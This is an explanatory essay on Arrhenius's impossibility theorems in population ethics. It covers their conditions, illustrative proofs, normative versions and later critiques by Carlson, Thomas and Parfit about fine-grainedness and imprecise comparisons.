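Denying Non-Elitism means accepting that a slight loss to one of the best off can outweigh gains to any number of worse-off people, even if each gain is much larger than the loss. General Non-Extreme Priority rules out the opposite extreme. Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, violates it. Suppose one person is in terrible pain and a vast number of others have blissful lives. Maximin ranks this population below one in which everyone suffers terribly, but slightly less than that one person.

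Egalitarian Dominance and Weak Quality Addition bring the number of conditions to five. Invented figures can illustrate the proof. Suppose that ten lives at −100 are bad enough for the Weak Non-Sadism Condition, so that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those ten. Suppose also that 1,010 people live at level 3. Weak Quality Addition requires that adding some group of excellent lives to this population be at least as good as adding any number of lives at 3. Suppose that 100 lives at 100 are such a group.

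| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lives at 100 and 1,010 at 3 | | |
| 1,100 lives at 100 and 10 at −100 | at least as good | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 1,100 lives at 100 and 200,000 at 1 | at least as good | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 201,100 lives at 2 | at least as good | Non-Elitism |
| 201,100 lives at 3 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |

The final population consists of the 1,010 people at level 3 and another 200,090 at the same level. Adding those 200,090 lives is therefore better than adding the 100 lives at level 100, which contradicts the supposition.

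Two rows of the table stand for long chains of smaller changes. In one, ten people fall from 3 to −100 one step at a time, and at each step enough others rise from very low to very high welfare to make up for it. In the levelling, people at 100 drop to 99 while some of those at 1 rise to join them, then the enlarged group drops to 98 and more people join, until everyone is at 2. Even if one person's rise always made up for one other person's drop, the group would double in each of 98 rounds, growing from 1,100 to more than 10³² people. Non-Elitism alone might require a number this large, although the 200,000 in the table is enough for someone who adds up welfare. Each exchange concerns one person's small loss, which is easy to imagine, but many of the exchanges involve populations so large that the earlier doubts about intuition apply again.

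The chain of small drops implies what Arrhenius calls "bad lives for very good lives". For any number of people with terrible lives, some much larger number of excellent lives would make the population at least as good as one of the same size in which everyone's life is barely worth living. He does not find this clearly unacceptable, and he cites Alastair Norcross, who observes that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would very probably save many American lives each year. Most people do not think it clearly wrong to have no such limit, although the benefit of driving faster is mainly convenience.

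Arrhenius argues that to reject a condition, one should find a pair of populations that it ranks wrongly, not just show that it leads to an unwelcome result when combined with transitivity. This demand is useful, but it favours the theorems. If a long chain of reasoning ends in a plainly false conclusion, at least one step is false too, even if nobody can say which.

Three familiar theories each violate only one of the five conditions. Total Utilitarianism violates Weak Quality Addition, Average Utilitarianism violates Weak Non-Sadism, and Maximin violates General Non-Extreme Priority. Anyone willing to give up one of these three conditions can therefore have a consistent theory, but must also accept the implications that led Arrhenius to reject it.

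### From better outcomes to right actions

Without transitivity, the contradictions disappear, because each population in a chain could be at least as good as the one before while the first is still better than the last. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that such results show that "better than" is not transitive.

The difficulty returns when someone has to choose among the populations. According to act-consequentialism, an action is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. Arrhenius thinks that the conditions would lose little plausibility if they were stated with "better than" throughout. The populations would then form a cycle in which each is worse than another, so every available action would be wrong. He rejects this result by appealing to Jan Österberg's principle of Separate Satisfiability, which holds that in any situation at least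 one available action is not wrong.

Someone could instead reply that no action in such a situation is right or wrong. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, accepts that this reply satisfies Separate Satisfiability but objects that it leaves people without guidance.

Another way out is to stop ranking outcomes and ask directly what people may do. David Boonin-Vail had argued that the Mere Addition Paradox can be solved when it is put in these terms. This approach is attractive because permissibility seems to have no counterpart to transitivity. Gregory Kavka proposed one: if you may choose P when the only alternative is Q, and may choose Q when the only alternative is R, then you may choose P when all three are available.

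Parfit's counterexample concerns a woman with these options:

- P: have a child with a disability that is not severe.
- Q: have no child.
- R: have the same child in a way that ensures he has no disability.

If she can choose only between P and Q, or only between Q and R, either option seems permissible. Kavka's principle then implies that she may choose P when she could also choose R, but it seems wrong to give the child a disability she could have prevented. Whether an action is wrong depends on what else one could do, but the value of an outcome is usually thought not to depend on this.

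Arrhenius therefore writes his normative conditions so that each applies within a single choice. Most have the form "if choosing X is wrong in this situation, choosing Y is wrong too". He illustrates this form with two friends, Erik and Krister, who need equal help with their gardens on the same day. If it would be wrong to help Krister, perhaps because you have promised to help your aunt, it would also be wrong to help Erik.

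The fifth theorem applies this to the second. Suppose that someone must choose among the four populations in the first table above:

1. Choosing 1,010 lives at 2 is wrong, because 1,010 lives at 3 are available.
2. By the normative version of Inequality Aversion, choosing 10 lives at 101 and 1,000 at 1 is then wrong too.
3. By the normative version of Dominance Addition, so is choosing 10 lives at 100.
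4. By the normative version of the Quality Condition, so is choosing 1,010 lives at 3.

Every option is wrong, which contradicts Separate Satisfiability, and the argument does not rely on transitivity. The sixth theorem does the same with the conditions of the third. Arrhenius returned to the normative question in *The paradoxes of future generations and normative theory* (2004).

Parfit's example also raises a problem for the third step. Suppose that having the child would make the parents slightly happier. P is wrong because R is available, and the normative version of Dominance Addition then implies that having no child is also wrong, which is hard to believe. A defender could answer that people have a special liberty over whether to have children, so other things are not equal. But the example shows that one option can be wrong for a reason that does not apply to another. The sixth theorem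 does not use Dominance Addition, though most of its conditions likewise imply that if one option is wrong, so is another.

### Three responses

The thesis ends with three possible responses to the theorems. One can give up a condition, become a sceptic who thinks that considered moral beliefs are not justified, or explain why the theorems do not matter for moral justification. Arrhenius cannot accept the first two. He thinks the third deserves more attention, but he has no proposal of his own.

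Sceptics respond that if even our most carefully considered moral beliefs contradict each other, we should distrust moral beliefs in general. Moberger (2024) argues in *Impossible Ethics* that this does not follow. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each is extremely reliable. So a contradiction among plausible beliefs need not discredit them all. The comparison is less reassuring for a list of five conditions, because one false belief in five is a much higher error rate than one in a trillion.

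Parfit suggested to Arrhenius that one could pursue the third response by "quarantining" the theorems. Moral theories also run into trouble with infinite amounts of welfare, yet this does not reduce our confidence in how they handle finite amounts. Similarly, we might still trust theories that deal well with choices where the number of people is fixed, and doubt them only when it varies.

Arrhenius answers that the cases differ, because he had already excluded infinite populations on the grounds that intuitions about them are unreliable. Finite populations of different sizes are not hard to understand, so anyone who wants to set them aside must give a reason to distrust the intuitions behind the theorems. Even then, he says, quarantining them would be only half a solution, because a vast number of decisions affect how many people will live.

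## After 2000: later theorems, the promised book and the critics

Every theorem in the thesis relies on a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a similar conclusion. A philosopher who accepts that conclusion can therefore reject the condition and keep the others. Arrhenius spent much of the next decade weakening this condition, while critics tried to avoid the results by questioning what the proofs assume about welfare.

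### From the Repugnant to the Very Repugnant Conclusion

The theorem in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) appeared six months after the thesis, but Arrhenius had been presenting it at conferences since 1995. It uses the Addition Principle instead of the Mere Addition Principle. According to the Addition Principle, if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still. Arrhenius proves that no theory can satisfy this principle, a dominance condition and a limit on the priority given to slightly bad lives while also avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The last of these is that an unequal population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

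This theorem is less general than those in the thesis, because it compares averages and assumes that a theory ranks every pair of populations. Arrhenius concedes that the proof fails without a complete ranking.

Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X* disputes the theorem but omits two of its conditions, avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion and the limit on priority. Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, satisfies all the remaining conditions. Arrhenius had himself used Maximin to show why the limit was needed. Refuting Hyde's version would therefore not refute Arrhenius's theorem.

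The larger problem was that some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, Hare, Tännsjö and Ryberg, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius responded by looking for a worse conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living would be better.

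Total Utilitarianism implies this too. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of 1,000 billion. A billion people at −100 and 1,101 billion at level 1 have a total of 1,001 billion, so the second population counts as better. Arrhenius suggests that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one because suffering matters more than happiness. But giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much, the second population is still better with 2,001 billion lives at level 1. An additive theory avoids the conclusion only if it holds that no number of drab lives can make up for the terrible ones.

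In *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* (2003), Arrhenius revised his version of the Mere Addition Paradox, replacing the Quality Condition with the requirement that a theory avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He then needed stronger assumptions about trade-offs between people, namely General Non-Extreme Priority and a form of Non-Elitism that applies regardless of who else exists. He also kept Dominance Addition, which critical-level theorists reject.

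He removed it in *One More Axiological Impossibility Theorem* (2009) and used the Weak Non-Sadism Condition instead. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) expands that paper and gives a full proof. Four of its five conditions are those of the thesis's fourth theorem. The fifth is still called Weak Quality Addition, but its content has changed. The thesis compares adding excellent lives with adding any number of lives barely worth living. In the later version, adding the excellent lives need only be at least as good as adding the lives barely worth living together with some number of terrible ones. Anyone who thinks that terrible lives never improve a population will find this easier to accept.

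Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is therefore no longer enough to escape the contradiction, though a total utilitarian can still escape by also accepting the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Accepting only the Repugnant Conclusion is harder than Arrhenius's remark about suffering suggests. Take an enormous population at level 1. By General Non-Extreme Priority, ten of these people can fall to −100 if enough others rise to 100. By the form of Non-Elitism used in 2003, the people at 100 can then drop to 2 if enough of those still at 1 rise to 2. The resulting population, with ten terrible lives and a vast number of drab ones, is at least as good as the original. If the original was better than some group of excellent lives, so is this one. Someone who wants to accept only the Repugnant Conclusion must reject one of these trade-offs.

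Thomas found a mistake in the proof of the 2009 and 2011 theorem. The new condition lets the number of terrible lives depend on who else exists. Arrhenius fixes that number for one background population and works out how many excellent lives would make up for them. He then adds those excellent lives to the background and proceeds as if the number still held. Thomas's repaired version derives the contradiction from a slightly stronger condition, in which the same amount of suffering works for every background population. Thomas thinks the difference, though not easy to grasp, matters little.

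Agreement that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has also weakened. In 2021, the journal *Utilitas* published a statement by 29 economists and philosophers that a minimally adequate approach to population ethics need not avoid it. What counts as avoiding it is unclear too. Spears and Budolfson show in *Repugnant conclusions* that writers have used several formal definitions, each covering only some of the relevant cases. Average Utilitarianism, for example, avoids the conclusion as Parfit stated it but not its counterpart for adding people to an existing population.

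The choice of definition affects what one can prove. Sakamoto (2022) describes a class of rankings that avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying standard axioms of welfare economics. Among other things, these axioms require rankings to ignore who people are and to favour transfers from the better off to the worse off. But Sakamoto also shows that stronger versions of the requirements to avoid the two conclusions lead to new impossibilities.

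### The book

Arrhenius planned to collect the theorems in a monograph with Oxford University Press. A draft called *Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations* dates from 2009. His 2011 chapter cites the book as a 2011 publication titled *Population Ethics*. In October 2013, he listed it as "forthcoming, 2014". He described its argument in *Précis Population Ethics* (2017). *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022) again lists it as forthcoming, under its full title. As of December 2026, its publication remains unconfirmed. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) is a separate collection of papers that Arrhenius edited with three colleagues.

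The book draft grew well beyond the 225 pages of the thesis. *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (Carlson 2015) cites page 391 of a version from September 2012. The book adds the results of 2003 and 2009 to the thesis's four theorems about value, so later writers call those results Arrhenius's fifth and sixth theorems. They are different from the fifth and sixth theorems of the thesis, which concern right and wrong action.

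In the précis, Arrhenius also gives the problem a practical setting, which he had avoided in the thesis. He begins with climate change and with nuclear waste, which has to stay isolated for at least 100,000 years. He then compares two futures much like the A- and B-futures of the thesis, but adds population figures. One has perhaps ten billion people per generation, most with lives barely worth living, and the other has about one billion, most with long and very good lives.

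Arrhenius's conclusion is more hopeful in tone than the end of the thesis, but no more definite. He calls moral nihilism only one of many possible responses and suggests that philosophers may have to give up some entrenched ways of thinking, but he doesn't say which. He was still working on the question in September 2025, when he gave a talk at McGill University called "Impossibility Theorems and Moral Justification".

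### Are there always small steps between two lives?

Carlson regards Arrhenius's theorems as the most impressive results of their kind and finds all the conditions of the 2011 theorem very plausible. But he objects to the assumption that a finite number of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. The proofs depend on it because they move people from excellent lives to drab or terrible ones in small steps. On some theories of welfare the assumption is false, because certain goods matter more than any amount of others.

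In a simple theory invented here for illustration, two whole numbers describe the welfare of each life. The first measures the most important goods and evils, and the second everyday pleasures and pains. The important goods have absolute priority, so a life at (1, 0) is better than a life at (0, 1,000). Someone who starts at (1, 0) can lose everyday pleasures one at a time forever without getting down to (0, 1,000). Each level has a next one below it, yet infinitely many levels lie between these two lives.

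A theory could rank populations by their total of important goods and use everyday pleasures only to break ties. If a "slight" difference is always a difference in everyday pleasures, this theory satisfies all five conditions.

| Condition | Why the theory satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | The better-off population has more important goods, or the same amount and more everyday pleasure. |
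| General Non-Extreme Priority | One person loses a little pleasure, while others gain important goods. |
| Non-Elitism | One person loses a little pleasure, while others gain at least as much pleasure, or gain important goods. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Adding any number of lives with positive welfare is better than adding one life at (−1, 0). |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding one life at (1, 0) is better than adding one at (−1, 0) and any number at levels such as (0, 1). |

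The drawback is that the slightest loss of important goods to one person outweighs any gain in everyday pleasure, however large and however many people receive it. This violates Inequality Aversion, which the thesis used in its second and third theorems. Arrhenius had made a similar objection to Griffin's view. But as Thomas points out, Inequality Aversion owes some of its appeal to the assumption of small steps. If two lives differ in kind, it's less surprising that many small gains cannot make up for one such loss.

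In 2011, Arrhenius repeated his reply that the proof can use a selection of separate, closely spaced levels. Carlson shows that this does not work for theories with two ranks of goods. Any selection with only finitely many levels between each pair must somewhere jump from one amount of important goods to another. Under the exact conditions, neighbouring levels count as only slightly different, so at that jump the exact conditions require something the informal conditions do not.

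Arrhenius later named the assumption Finite Fine-grainedness and defended it directly. He argued that if a good life is made slightly worse over and over, by shortening it by a minute or two or adding a minor pain, then after a finite number of changes it will be no better than any given worse life. To resist this, a defender of the two-number theory has to say that one of those lost minutes or minor pains takes away a whole unit of the important goods. That is hard to believe about something like friendship, so Arrhenius has the stronger argument here. Still, his defence is a claim about what makes lives go well. The thesis had presented its results as holding whatever welfare consists of, and they do not hold if welfare has this two-level structure.

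The dispute is part of a wider one about arguments that cross a large difference by small steps. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that some of these arguments are invalid and gives one from population ethics as an important example. A series of steps can go on forever without reaching the end of the scale. For example, someone who starts at 2 and keeps halving the remaining distance to 1, going to 1½, then 1¼, and so on, never reaches 1. Arrhenius's proofs avoid this error because they assume a finite number of steps, but this makes them depend even more on the assumption that Carlson attacks.

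### Imprecise comparisons

Parfit sought a solution in how populations are ranked. In his Rolf Schock Prize lecture, he proposed that a difference in the number of people is enough to make two worlds only imprecisely comparable. Arrhenius objected and urged him to trace imprecision to conflicts between values instead. They were to publish their papers together in the journal *Theoria* in 2016. At the last minute, Parfit adopted the view Arrhenius had recommended, so he no longer held the position that Arrhenius criticised in his paper. Arrhenius replied to the revised proposal after Parfit's death.

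Parfit explains imprecision by comparing geniuses. Einstein and Mozart may be imprecisely equal, and so may Mozart and the physicist Niels Bohr, although Einstein was greater than Bohr. Imprecise equality is not transitive, so a population of excellent lives at the start of a long series can be better than the drab one at the end, even if each population is only imprecisely equal to the next. Parfit has in mind a conflict between the amount of welfare people have and the quality of the best things in their lives, such as art, science and deep love.

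Parfit's proposal amounts to rejecting some of Arrhenius's conditions, since these require one population to be better than another, or at least as good. But he replaces them with weaker claims that may seem close enough. In one step of the Mere Addition argument, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 while everyone else rises from 95 to 99. Parfit says this would not be an improvement and the two populations would be imprecisely equal. He admits this is implausible but finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

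Arrhenius doubts that the step involves any conflict of values. The best things in life may get slightly worse for a few people, but they can get better for many more. Everyone might even keep the same best things, and the difference in welfare could come entirely from how pains are distributed.

This possibility causes more trouble at the end of the series. Parfit describes "Roller-Coaster Z", a world where people enjoy all the best things in life but also suffer so much that their lives are barely worth living. A loss of quality cannot explain why this world would be worse than one with excellent lives, because both contain the same best things. If Parfit accepts that enough roller-coaster lives would be better than the excellent ones, Egalitarian Dominance implies that an equally large population of dull, painless lives, all slightly better than the roller-coaster lives, would be better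 still. The dull population would then be better than the excellent one, which is the version of the Repugnant Conclusion that Parfit most wanted to avoid.

Arrhenius also points out that the argument can use Non-Elitism, which only weighs one person's slight loss against gains at least as large. A single person's gain may be only imprecisely comparable with that loss, but the comparison should eventually become clear as more people gain. Imprecision that persisted however many people gained would be "greedy", a term Arrhenius takes from Broome.

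This is a strong reply as long as the loss is slight. If the best-off person loses something that differs in kind from what the others gain, increasing the number of people who gain may never outweigh the loss, and the disagreement is again about whether small steps connect any two lives. Arrhenius acknowledges that a complete answer to Parfit would require examining that assumption more closely, which he left for another occasion. He returned to incommensurability in two papers with H. Orri Stefánsson in 2024.
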